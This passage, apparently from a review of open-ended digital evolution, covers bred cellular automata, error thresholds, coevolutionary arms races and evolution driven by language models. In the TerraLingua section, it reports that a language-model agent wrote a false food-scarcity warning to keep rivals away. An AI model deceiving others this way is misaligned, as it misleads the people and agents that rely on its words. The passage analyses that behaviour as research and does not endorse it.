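Sharma plans to let worlds reproduce, giving more offspring to those that sustain complexity. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) have already bred worlds, selecting them for novelty rather than complexity. Their worlds are Petri Dish cellular automata, grids on which several small neural networks compete for territory. Each network keeps learning, by gradient descent, to occupy more cells. A single such world often freezes, dissolves into noise or is taken over by one network.

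Berdica and colleagues ran 30 worlds side by side. Every five rounds, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter. A world scored well if its territories changed hands differently from those of worlds in an archive, and if it looked different from the other 29, as measured by an image-recognition network.

Breeding the worlds helped. The average score dipped at first and then rose until the runs ended at 500 rounds. The bred worlds produced spirals, gliders and clusters of cells that sent out colonies. The original system with its standard settings produced noise, and worlds with randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles.

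But the designers defined the score, and their method selects for higher scores. The archive has a fixed capacity and discards its oldest entries, so a discarded behaviour could later count as new. Berdica and colleagues also measured complexity, using a measure that is low for both uniform patterns and noise. Complexity averaged about 0.21, and they describe the population as approaching a stable state. New patterns kept appearing, but there is no evidence that they kept getting more complex.

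### Undecidability

A more theoretical explanation is that a world's future may be too predictable. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can always answer it correctly, as with whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, an earlier proof showed that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in one class of systems. These systems have infinitely many possible states, never cycle, and contain in each state everything needed to compute the next. Asking whether a particular adaptation will ever appear is then like asking whether a program will ever stop.

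The proof does not apply directly to any real run. A computer has finite memory, so a deterministic world must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. That could easily take longer than the age of the universe, so such repetition does not explain why worlds stall after a few thousand generations. The proof's condition is also only a necessary one, and may be far from sufficient.

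The same study tested related mechanisms on random networks of 100 switches, each turned on or off by others. It gave high scores to networks that kept moving among several long-lasting cycles. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally switched at random between sets of rules did best when connections were sparse, but only if the wiring was fairly even and all the switches updated together. With uneven wiring and irregular updates, their scores fell almost to zero. Constant random changes to the rules worked poorly throughout.

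These experiments were deliberate interventions, and they show some ways to keep a system from settling down. But random switching is not the same as undecidability, and the networks did not reproduce or compete. The claim that undecidability would help a population keep adapting is still only an argument.

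## Selection for simplicity, arms races and population size

The takeovers in Lenia suggest that evolution can stall before it has explored most of what a world makes possible. The cause may then be how evolution searches, or how little space and time the experimenters gave it.

### The cost of copying

Extra code slows copying, so selection tends to remove it unless it provides a compensating benefit. This selection for shorter programs is called parsimony pressure, and it was seen in Tierra when all organisms got equal turns. In Avida, an organism's fitness is its merit, which determines its share of processor time, divided by the number of instructions it must execute to copy itself.

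Suppose copying time is proportional to length, and a program of 100 instructions needs ten more to perform a logic operation that doubles its merit. With all ten in place, its fitness rises by about 82 per cent. With only nine, its merit stays the same and its fitness falls by about 8 per cent. Selection therefore tends to remove the unfinished feature, unless the first nine instructions are useful for something else.

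Genomes can still grow despite parsimony pressure when new abilities bring large fitness gains. Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, traced the ancestry of the fittest organisms in 100 Avida populations with a low mutation rate. Most insertions along these lines of descent, which duplicated a stretch of the genome, were beneficial. When a new ability appeared, an insertion had occurred within the previous 20 ancestors 87 per cent of the time, and a deletion 60 per cent of the time. These lines of descent include only ancestors of the fittest organisms, so they under-represent harmful insertions.

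Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argued that selection can both build complexity and prevent it. Most random assemblies of parts do nothing useful, and working ones become rarer as the number of parts rises. But a small change to a working clock is much likelier to produce another working clock than a random heap of gears is. By preserving designs that work, selection gives later mutations a better starting point. It also confines the search to the neighbourhood of whatever is successful now. Miconi concluded that the greatest complexity in a population will keep rising only under three conditions:

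- The encoding must allow working designs of any complexity.
- The search must not impose a fixed ceiling on complexity.
- At any time, more of the possible changes must lead to successful designs of equal or greater complexity than to designs that would make the starting points of those changes unsuccessful.

A single very efficient, simple competitor can violate the last condition, much as the fast-spreading patterns did in Lenia. But nobody can count all the possible changes in a real run, so the condition is more useful for explaining a stall afterwards than for predicting one.

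Miconi also denied that natural selection generally favours complexity. On this view, life began near the minimum possible complexity, and lineages then became simpler or more complex, which was enough to raise the maximum. Dust mites, for example, have lost their stomachs. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some tumour cells became contagious and now live as single-celled parasites, reversing the transition to multicellular life. Natural evolution therefore seems roughly neutral with respect to complexity, while artificial evolution, as Miconi noted, seems strongly biased against its continued growth.

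### How copying errors limit length

Long genomes also have a disadvantage because each additional site can be miscopied. In 1971 Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before errors destroy it. In the simplest version of his model, one sequence copies itself σ times as fast as every other sequence. Each of its L sites is miscopied with probability μ.

A site is copied correctly with probability 1 − μ, so the whole sequence is copied correctly with probability (1 − μ)^L. For every copy that a competitor makes, the best sequence makes σ copies, of which σ(1 − μ)^L are perfect on average. It can hold its place only if

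σ(1 − μ)^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives ln σ + L ln(1 − μ) > 0. When μ is small, ln(1 − μ) is very nearly −μ, so the condition becomes

L < ln σ / μ

This limit is called the error threshold. Here it is for three cases:

| Advantage of the best sequence, σ | Error rate per site, μ | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | about 69 sites |
| 2 | 0.0025 | about 277 sites |
| 16 | 0.01 | about 277 sites |

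Cutting the error rate to a quarter allows four times as many sites. Without better copying, the advantage would have to rise from 2 to 16 to allow as many.

The derivation ignores mutations that turn a faulty sequence back into the best one, an approximation that *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* also uses. Beyond the threshold, the population loses its best sequence and drifts among the possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes. The limit posed a puzzle about early life called Eigen's paradox. According to *Hypercycle*, accurate copying needs complicated machinery, but the sequences that encode this machinery are too long to survive inaccurate copying.

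Gupta and colleagues tested how mutation rate affects genome length in Avida. They ran 100 populations at each of six mutation rates, from 0.0025 to 0.1 per site, starting from a genome of 20 instructions. After 200,000 generations, populations with higher mutation rates had shorter genomes and fewer abilities. In further populations, the team changed the rate halfway through. Genomes shrank when the rate rose from 0.0025 to 0.1, and grew when it fell from 0.1 to 0.0025. This is good evidence that the mutation rate itself affects genome length.

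The simple formula nevertheless predicts the actual lengths poorly. Some evolved genomes were long enough to acquire nearly 25 mutations per generation. By the formula, they could persist only if they reproduced about 60 billion times as fast as their competitors. The formula probably fails because many mutations do no harm, and *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* also notes that effectively neutral mutations loosen the limit. L is therefore better understood as the number of sites where mutations are harmful.

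That makes the error threshold an unlikely explanation for Tierra's plateau in complexity. At Tierra's rate of one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, a twofold advantage would allow between about 690 and 1,730 instructions that matter, far more than the 26 to 44 that Standish found in the later organisms. Even allowing for Tierra's other sources of mutation, those organisms seem to have been well below the limit.

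### Arms races and cycles

Selection might favour complexity more consistently if each improvement in one population set a harder problem for another. When predators get faster, for example, prey must get faster or find another defence, and the predators must then respond. Biologists call this an arms race. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who analysed arms races in 1979, warned that the escalation can stop. One side may drive the other extinct or reach its best possible design, both may settle on designs that small changes can't improve, or the two may cycle through the same adaptations.

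Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, observed such circling in simulations of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but could sense the predator only within a few centimetres. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the prey's score was the reverse. The two populations, each of 100 robots, evolved for 100 generations, with robots facing the best opponents from the previous ten generations.

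Two broad strategies evolved on each side:

| Predator's strategy | Usually beats | Usually loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the prey | Prey that stays still near a wall | Prey that keeps moving fast |
| Wait, and attack when the prey comes close | Prey that keeps moving fast | Prey that stays still near a wall |

When predators chase, prey do better by moving fast. Predators then do better by waiting, which makes it safer for prey to stay still. Once prey stay still, chasing becomes worthwhile again. Each switch helps against current opponents, but after four switches both populations are back where they started.

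In the most successful run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared after 15 generations, and returned at generations 58 and 98. Predators that waited appeared at generation 10, gave way to chasers after 28 generations, and returned at generation 57. To check for lasting progress, Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of every generation against the best opponents of all generations. Averaged over ten runs, performance did not improve. Later robots often lost to opponents from much earlier generations.

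When the prey also had a camera, both populations improved over many generations, presumably because prey could refine an escape instead of switching to another strategy. Drawing opponents from all previous generations also reduced cycling, since a robot could no longer succeed by beating only recent ones. But once the prey had cameras, robots evolved with this method were no better overall than those evolved without it. As old opponents accumulate, the current ones exert less and less selection pressure.

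Runs much longer than a hundred generations can show the same lack of progress. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, with five runs for each method. Under ordinary coevolution, the robots got no better against old or future opponents, and their behaviour grew no more complex.

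Another method filtered out opportunists by evolving ten robots at a time against ten opponents, then testing them against all 80 and keeping only those that did well overall. On a scale where faster captures score higher, predators at the end of the run scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against contemporary prey. Both sides had improved, though this was hardly visible in scores between contemporaries.

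Behaviour also became more complex, as measured by how much the robots varied their speed and direction, but this complexity levelled off at about generation 90,000. The prey kept getting better against the final predators until about generation 120,000. Preventing cycles therefore made the arms race much longer. However, the designers added the filter that prevented them, so the experiment does not show that intrinsic selection would escape cycling by itself.

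*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared a version of this filter with three methods that store past opponents. All four produced progress in the long run, but only the filter did so in every phase. Even the filter's champions had odd weaknesses. For example, one generally effective predator spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth.

That case illustrates why complexity in one population need not produce complexity in the other. Miconi pointed out that a simple opponent can often defeat a complex one by exploiting a single weakness. If this happens repeatedly, moderately complex designs die out before they can evolve into more complex ones.

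### Fewer and larger individuals

Complexity can also grow through major transitions, but each one leaves fewer individuals. If a world has room for a million simple organisms and each transition combines 100 individuals into one, it has room for 10,000 individuals after one transition, 100 after two, and one after three.

Taylor and colleagues report that David Ackley, at the York workshop, took the argument to its end point, a single individual that lives for ever. Guillaume Beslon expected trouble before that point, because beneficial mutations are less likely to spread through small populations. He thought that designers of digital worlds might avoid this problem, for instance by choosing a suitable fitness landscape, but it was unclear whether the result would be open-ended.

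Wolfgang Banzhaf was more hopeful about novelty in general. Each new level of organization multiplies the number of possible combinations, so a world could keep producing new things almost indefinitely without endless transitions. But limited resources also restrict how many of those combinations can be tried.

The argument about transitions implies that any finite world eventually reaches a limit. It does not explain why Tierra or Avida stalled when they did, since their populations had not shrunk through repeated transitions.

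### Were the runs too small?

Nathaniel Virgo suggested at York that open-ended evolution in computers might need little more than larger populations, larger spaces of possible organisms, richer fitness functions, weaker selection and more computer time. If so, many plateaus would be artefacts of small experiments.

Population size alone has a complicated effect. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, evolved Avida populations of different sizes for 250,000 generations, starting from a genome of 15 instructions. They ran 100 populations of each size. Some of their results were:

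| Individuals | Median final genome | Median number of logic operations | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 instructions | 4 | 47 of 100 |
| 1,000 | shorter than at 10,000 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 36 instructions | 1 | none |

Genomes were shortest in populations of about 50, which typically evolved no logic operations. In the smallest populations, genomes grew because selection was too weak to remove slightly harmful insertions, and some of the extra code later became useful. The largest populations produced enough mutations to include rare insertions that helped immediately. The figures for the smallest populations exclude those that died out, so they overstate the benefit of small size. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, small populations lost their advantage.

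In another system, described in *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, larger populations usually reached a higher plateau, but increasing the population beyond about 1,000 organisms made little difference. A larger population may not help much if something else is limiting evolution.

Geb allowed a better test because its creator could raise two limits together. Geb is a two-dimensional world of agents controlled by neural networks that develop from the agents' genes. The networks trigger the agents' interactions, which account for almost all selection. Agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another. Channon writes in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* that Geb was the first artificial system classified as having unbounded evolutionary activity, and the only one to pass the stricter version of the test for such activity.

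That test did not show whether individual agents kept getting more complex. No measure of complexity can grow forever in a fixed amount of computer memory, so Channon used Ackley's standard of indefinite scalability. A system meets this standard if, whenever growth reaches a ceiling, adding resources such as space or memory raises the ceiling without substantial redesign, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

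Channon varied the length of the world's sides from 10 to 80 cells, which raised the maximum population from 100 to 6,400 agents, and varied the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160. Channon ran each combination 20 times and measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes that contributed to the development of its network. The maximum complexity was the count for the agent with the most such genes.

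Enlarging only the world raised this maximum at first but then made less and less difference, and so did raising only the neuron limit. When Channon increased both together, the maximum kept rising throughout the range tested. A simplified form of the fitted curve is

maximum complexity ≈ a + b × min(ln W, ln M)

where W is the length of the world's sides, M is the neuron limit, and a and b are constants. The smaller of the two logarithms holds complexity back, so raising only the other has little effect.

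These results support the idea that some plateaus come from small worlds, but they also show that overcoming those plateaus takes a lot of computation. Because the growth is logarithmic, each doubling of both limits adds the same amount of complexity. Ten such additions would require a world with sides 1,024 times as long and room for about a million times as many agents. Channon's runs took years of computing time and covered only an eightfold increase in each limit, so it is unknown whether the trend continues much further.

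Raising the neuron limit alone did not keep increasing the count, and neither did enlarging the world alone. These controls help rule out two less interesting explanations, that a higher limit simply let useless genes accumulate and that larger populations merely offered more chances to find an unusual agent. The two effects might still have contributed in combination.

It is also hard to tell what the extra genes did. Channon acknowledged that Geb's behaviour is difficult to interpret, and that observers could directly identify little beyond the fighting, fleeing, following and mimicking already reported. The count of active genes is therefore evidence of growing complexity in the networks, but not of increasing competence. Channon recommended making it easier to see what has evolved in future systems.

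Channon thought that logarithmic growth could still produce more complex behaviour than any yet seen in artificial life. Matching the complexity of living things in a feasible time would almost certainly require faster growth, perhaps by getting evolution to produce its own major transitions. Since no computer could simulate the whole history from scattered hydrogen and helium to life, designers would have to build in some of the early steps. They would also have to keep enlarging the world, because each transition would reduce the number of individuals that a world of a given size could hold.

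## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

Channon expected that designers of digital worlds would have to build in some of evolution's early steps. A language model lets them build in far more, because training on human writing and code has given it a lot of information about what works. Ray had to design a special machine language because random changes would otherwise have broken almost every program. A language model can edit ordinary code and often produce a program that still does something sensible.

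Some researchers use language models to propose mutations. Others use them to judge which new tasks or worlds are interesting, a quality that Packard and colleagues admitted was vague and subjective. In a few systems, a language model controls the organisms themselves.

### How Digital Red Queen works

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for the 1984 game Core War. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can eliminate an opponent by writing an instruction into its path that stops any process that executes it.

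In each round, the system evolves a warrior to beat the champions of all earlier rounds. It repeats five steps:

1. **Archive.** It keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each square of the grid holds only the best warrior of its kind.
2. **Parent.** It picks a warrior from the grid at random.
3. **Edit.** It gives a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, the warrior's code and a short manual for the language, and asks for changes that could improve performance.
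4. **Test.** It runs battles between the new warrior and the earlier champions. At every time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. In a two-warrior battle worth 2 points, a warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through scores 1.5.
5. **Admission.** The new warrior enters the square for its kind if the square is empty or the occupant scored lower.

The grid method, MAP-Elites, gives weak but unusual warriors a chance to leave descendants. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

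They first evolved warriors against one human-written opponent at a time, with 1,000 edits for each of 294 opponents. Warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7 per cent of the human-written warriors on average. Between them, the evolved warriors beat 89.1 per cent. But they were specialists, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 lineages for several rounds, adding each champion to the list of opponents. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in the evolution. Champions from later rounds could beat or tie with a larger share of these, so the evolved warriors were becoming more generally competent. Their behaviour, measured by their scores against each of the 317, changed less and less. Separate lineages also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied.

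Part of the slowdown came from the experiment's design, because each new champion made up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents. The convergence between lineages was a surprise, though it was weak and visible only across many runs. As in the predator and prey experiments, facing more past opponents reduced cycling. Rock-paper-scissors relationships among champions fell by 77 per cent when warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of one.

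### Models that choose or write the tasks

POET used a formula to decide which new courses were novel. Such formulas can reward trivial variations, as when a household robot keeps learning to lay out the cutlery in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used language models to filter out such tasks. Its system favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate on them is changing. It then prompts GPT-3 or GPT-4 to identify which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do, and reduces the weight of the boring ones to a thousandth of its original value.

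One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also tested a grid world called BabyAI and a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. The table shows the median number of tasks learned:

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress only | Learning progress and a language model |
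|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, so the result mainly shows that the model's judgments matched theirs. In the kitchen, GPT-4 wrote new tasks, while the other two methods used randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard. That comparison does not separate the effect of choosing interesting tasks from the effect of choosing feasible ones. The experiments also don't show whether novelty would continue, because Crafter and BabyAI had fixed lists of tasks and the kitchen runs were only a hundredth as long as the others.

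A successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), goes further by writing each task as program code, including the landscape, the reward and the test for success. It trains a small wheeled robot on these tasks in a physics simulator. A language model proposes a task based on similar ones in an archive, and a second check discards the task if it adds nothing interesting. If the robot fails to learn a task, the model revises it, for example by removing some obstacles.

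In a run of 200 iterations, the system went from its three starting tasks to ones involving moving platforms, levers and deliveries. Faldor and colleagues trained no robots in that run because they assumed that every task was solvable. They did train robots in five shorter runs. In the one they described in detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6.

Faldor and colleagues measured progress with POET's count of new problems created and solved, but counted only problems that a language model also rated as interesting. The count was still rising when the computing budget ran out, and it was higher than in versions without the archive or without the interest rating. But the original POET's count also rose for thousands of iterations before it flattened, so a run with a few dozen tasks is weak evidence that this count would keep rising. The model that rated the tasks may also have the same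 biases as the model that proposed them. Faldor and colleagues could not rule out that some environments resembled training data, although they found no matches online.

### Searching for worlds by their appearance

Models trained on images can help choose the rules of a whole simulated world. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures that people consider similar tend to get similar lists.

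For each picture in a run, the program finds the most similar earlier picture. A world scores well if these closest matches are, on average, not very similar. A world that blinks between two patterns scores badly, since every picture after the second is a repeat.

The team scored all 262,144 worlds in a family of simple cellular automata. Conway's Game of Life, long admired for its variety, came in the top 5 per cent. They did not try the same search in Lenia or Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, because early experiments suggested novelty was hard to sustain in either. In one Lenia run, the CLIP numbers' rate of change levelled off just as the world appeared to settle down.

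These automata contain no populations under selection, so a high score is evidence that the pictures change, not that anything adapts. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) returned to Lenia and used vision-language models to steer the search towards continually new patterns. Berdica and colleagues used the same idea to evolve worlds.

### Language models as organisms

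In *TerraLingua* (2026), a language model controls each agent. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they must find food, and none lives longer than 100 time steps. They can talk, give or steal energy, and reproduce. They can also leave notes that other agents can read and revise. Offspring inherit their parent's personality scores with small changes, but the language model never changes, so lasting knowledge can build up only in the notes.

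The experiment compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps for each. Another language model rated every note from 0 to 5 for novelty, compared with all earlier notes in the same run. The results for four of the versions were:

| Version | Average length of run | Notes per agent | Notes rated above 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.31 | 0.21% |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 steps | 9.62 | 0.19% |
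| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 steps | 3.70 | 1.06% |
| Notes that agents cannot read | 2,251 steps | 3.29 | 0.12% |

Agents told to be creative wrote a lot but neglected finding food and reproducing, and their populations soon died out. Most notes scored zero for novelty. The scale also favours early notes. A simple greeting at step 0 received the full 5 points because nothing had come before it. The percentages cover whole runs, so they cannot show whether novelty declined during a run.

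*TerraLingua* bases its claim of open-ended cultural evolution partly on chains of notes, in which each note builds on an earlier one. In the standard version, the longest chain averaged 175 notes. Chains stayed short when agents could not read the notes, but that result was almost guaranteed. Most notes added nothing new, so a long chain may consist largely of small revisions. The evidence that agents built on earlier work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they kept inventing.

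### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, so it can also work on its own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) evolves such agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it tests changes instead. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, has the parent modify its own code, and then archives or discards the result. The agents cannot change how the archive works or how the system picks parents.

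Later systems changed those parts too. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive whole branches of descendants are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The paper calls the system fully open-ended and cites performance gains across several domains.

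That description mixes a mechanism with a hallmark, which the York workshop warned against. An editable procedure might help sustain novelty, but having one doesn't show that anything new is appearing. Better performance shows growing competence, which could come from many refinements of one design. Applying measures like those of Dolson and colleagues to the archive could show whether new kinds of agent keep appearing.

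### Measured loss of variety

Two studies from 2026 looked directly for stagnation. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They asked a language model to mutate a small program, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, using instructions such as "turn left if there is a wall ahead".

They counted how many different programs each chain visited, and how many different skeletons. A skeleton is the program's structure without its details, so changing "left" to "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton. The figures below are averages. The quoted phrases come from the instructions to the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

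| Source of mutations | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of part of the program | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model, "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model, "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Across 50 wordings of the instruction, most chains levelled off within 50 to 100 steps. In 87 per cent of them, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. The number of programs also depended on the model. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained only 6 programs, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on contained 301, counting the starting program.

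The random mutations show that many other programs were still possible in the language, so the model's tendencies caused the narrowing. Gurkan and colleagues used only one small language, though, and did not check whether programs with the same skeleton behaved differently. Selection might also push a population beyond the narrow range of programs the model tends to produce.

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, found narrowing in searches with selection. Language models designed molecules, wrote code for graphics processors, and chose small sets of points to represent a whole network. The team distinguished individual candidates from the principles behind them, such as a chemical scaffold that many molecules share. They saw strong evidence of a harmful collapse when a run met three conditions:

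- Its best result was well short of a known solution.
- Its best candidates relied on very few principles.
- It had almost stopped improving with at least 30 per cent of its budget left.

The effective number of principles is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of the best candidates that use each principle. If 49 of 50 molecules share one scaffold and the other has a different one, the effective number of scaffolds is about 1.1, not 2.

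Of 161 runs, 55 per cent showed strong evidence of collapse and another 23 per cent weaker evidence. With the four main language models, the effective number of scaffolds among the best 50 molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. The molecules still differed moderately in their details, so measuring only those details could miss the collapse. In the processor code, a new approach that started out slow seldom received much further work. This is a correlation, but it suggests how one principle can displace the rest.

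Narrowing was not always harmful. In a small network where the researchers could check every possible answer, searches typically ended within 5 per cent of the best one.

Ran and colleagues tried to prevent collapse on the molecule task with more random output, web searches and pairs of language models, but 54 per cent of those runs still showed strong evidence of it. They also gave the models a principle behind a known good solution. With this hint, the molecule runs using DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the best known score on average, but those using Qwen did not improve. For the processor code, they gave a similar hint after narrowing had begun, which improved 13 of 41 runs and made 9 worse.

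### Better variation or borrowed ideas?

If older worlds stalled because random mutation rarely produced anything useful, language models should have eased the problem. The Core War results give this some support. The model wrote poor warriors in one attempt, but repeated editing and testing produced good ones. Kumar and colleagues also point to AlphaEvolve, which used a similar approach to discover efficient algorithms for multiplying matrices. However, they mainly compared their method with asking the model directly, not with random mutation. Better mutations also cannot overcome some causes of a stall, such as rules that leave nothing new to evolve.

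A more pessimistic explanation is that these systems draw on a stock of human ideas and will stall when it runs low. People came up with levers, delivery tasks and manifestos before a model put them into a simulation. A search could look inventive for a long time by recombining such material. Zhang and colleagues say that OMNI's measure of what is interesting comes from human data, and they expect any such measure to become unreliable once a system optimizes for it. Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that a growing archive of discoveries could lead a model well beyond what people have written.

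The stalls measured so far do not fit either explanation well. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, people or earlier searches had already found better solutions, so the ideas had not run out. The searches had concentrated on a few principles and neglected the others. Gurkan and colleagues found that a model could produce less variety than random mutation. These failures resemble the takeovers in Lenia. A search that avoided early narrowing might still exhaust its borrowed ideas later. One direct test would be to leave particular ideas out of a model's training data and see whether the loop rediscovers them.

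These experiments reveal little about how agents could arise from nothing, because they start with a capable model. In TerraLingua, agents retaliated over stolen energy within the first five steps. One later wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its written reasoning said the purpose was to keep others out of its way. This looks goal-directed, but evolution changed only the agents' personality scores. The ability to plan and deceive came with the language model, as did any goals it had acquired in training, such as a tendency to seek reward. The self-editing systems also start with an agent that can write software. In the BFF soups, by contrast, even the ability to copy had to arise from random bytes.

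The Core War warriors are a partial exception, since they are short programs with no language model inside. Their increasing generality is evidence that selection against many opponents can favour broad competence. But a trained model proposed the changes, so the results do not show that blind variation would have found the same programs.

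## What kinds of agents digital evolution has produced

Apart from the systems built on language models, most digital worlds start with organisms that can do little beyond reproducing, so evolution has to produce any other abilities. Those abilities fall into four grades, according to how an organism chooses its actions:

| Grade | How the organism acts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Its current input settles its action, or the odds of each action | It treats the same input the same way, whatever happened earlier |
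| Memory | Earlier events also matter, according to an inherited rule | It treats the same input differently after different histories |
| Learning | Experience changes which action a signal triggers | It stops making mistakes with signals whose meaning it could not have inherited |
| Planning | It compares the likely outcomes of several actions before choosing | It acts well at the first attempt in a changed situation, and inspection finds a process that evaluates alternatives |

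Only planning clearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent plans, because a long enough list of fixed responses could produce the same behaviour.

A higher grade does not guarantee better results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most of the programs searched for good moves, but one evolved neural network won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

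### Foraging and attack without memory

Fixed responses can support fairly elaborate behaviour. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid, with no reward or score. Each agent has a small neural network that has no memory and never changes during the agent's life, so the agent cannot learn. The network chooses among ready-made actions such as moving, eating, attacking and reproducing. A child's network is a slightly altered copy of its parent's. Agents need water, energy and biomass, and the total amount of biomass is fixed.

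In one world, a beach slopes down to the sea. Agents that could sense only their own state and the contents of their own cell often strayed onto land, failed to find the way back and died. Their bodies took biomass out of the sea, which in one run starved the population to extinction after about 185,000 time steps. When agents also had a compass, some began travelling inland to collect the biomass and returning to the water, a behaviour Bejjani and colleagues call mining. An agent can presumably make this round trip without memory because it senses how much water it is carrying, which changes along the way.

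The team ran each version four times at each of five sizes, for up to 2 million steps. They counted a run as mining if the biomass lying on land fell at least 10 per cent from its peak:

| Width of the world, in cells | Agents at the start | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without compass: mined | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
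| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs are a small sample, but another 192 runs at two of the sizes showed the same pattern. Populations in worlds 128 cells wide died out at about 25 times the rate of those in worlds 512 cells wide and began mining at about a sixth of the rate.

Bejjani and colleagues also checked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared three sets of worlds with the same total area: 4 worlds 512 cells wide, 16 worlds 256 cells wide and 64 worlds 128 cells wide. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but unreliably in the smallest. This rules out simple averaging. The team favours a fairly ordinary explanation, that a larger population produces more mutants and is less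 likely to die out before a useful one appears. Starting with more agents made no clear difference, because the population soon settled at the number its resources could support.

A second set of experiments, in an open ocean, tested vision. All the agents had a compass and could attack, but only some could see the block of 7 by 7 cells around them. These are averages over four runs:

| Width of the world, in cells | Population with vision | Population without | Kills per attack with vision | Kills per attack without |
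|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Agents with vision moved less and ate more, and in the two larger worlds they attacked less often but much more accurately. The high kill rates of blind agents in small worlds are hard to interpret because blind agents sometimes crowded together, and one attack kills everything in a block of nine cells. A field of view of 3 by 3 cells helped little, and 9 by 9 was no better than 7 by 7.

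Since the two groups differed only in sight, this is good evidence that agents evolved to use it, and that it was more useful in larger worlds. However, the agents did not have to evolve the ability to eat or attack, only when to do each. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, said he did not know whether evolving a virtual octopus would need an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*).

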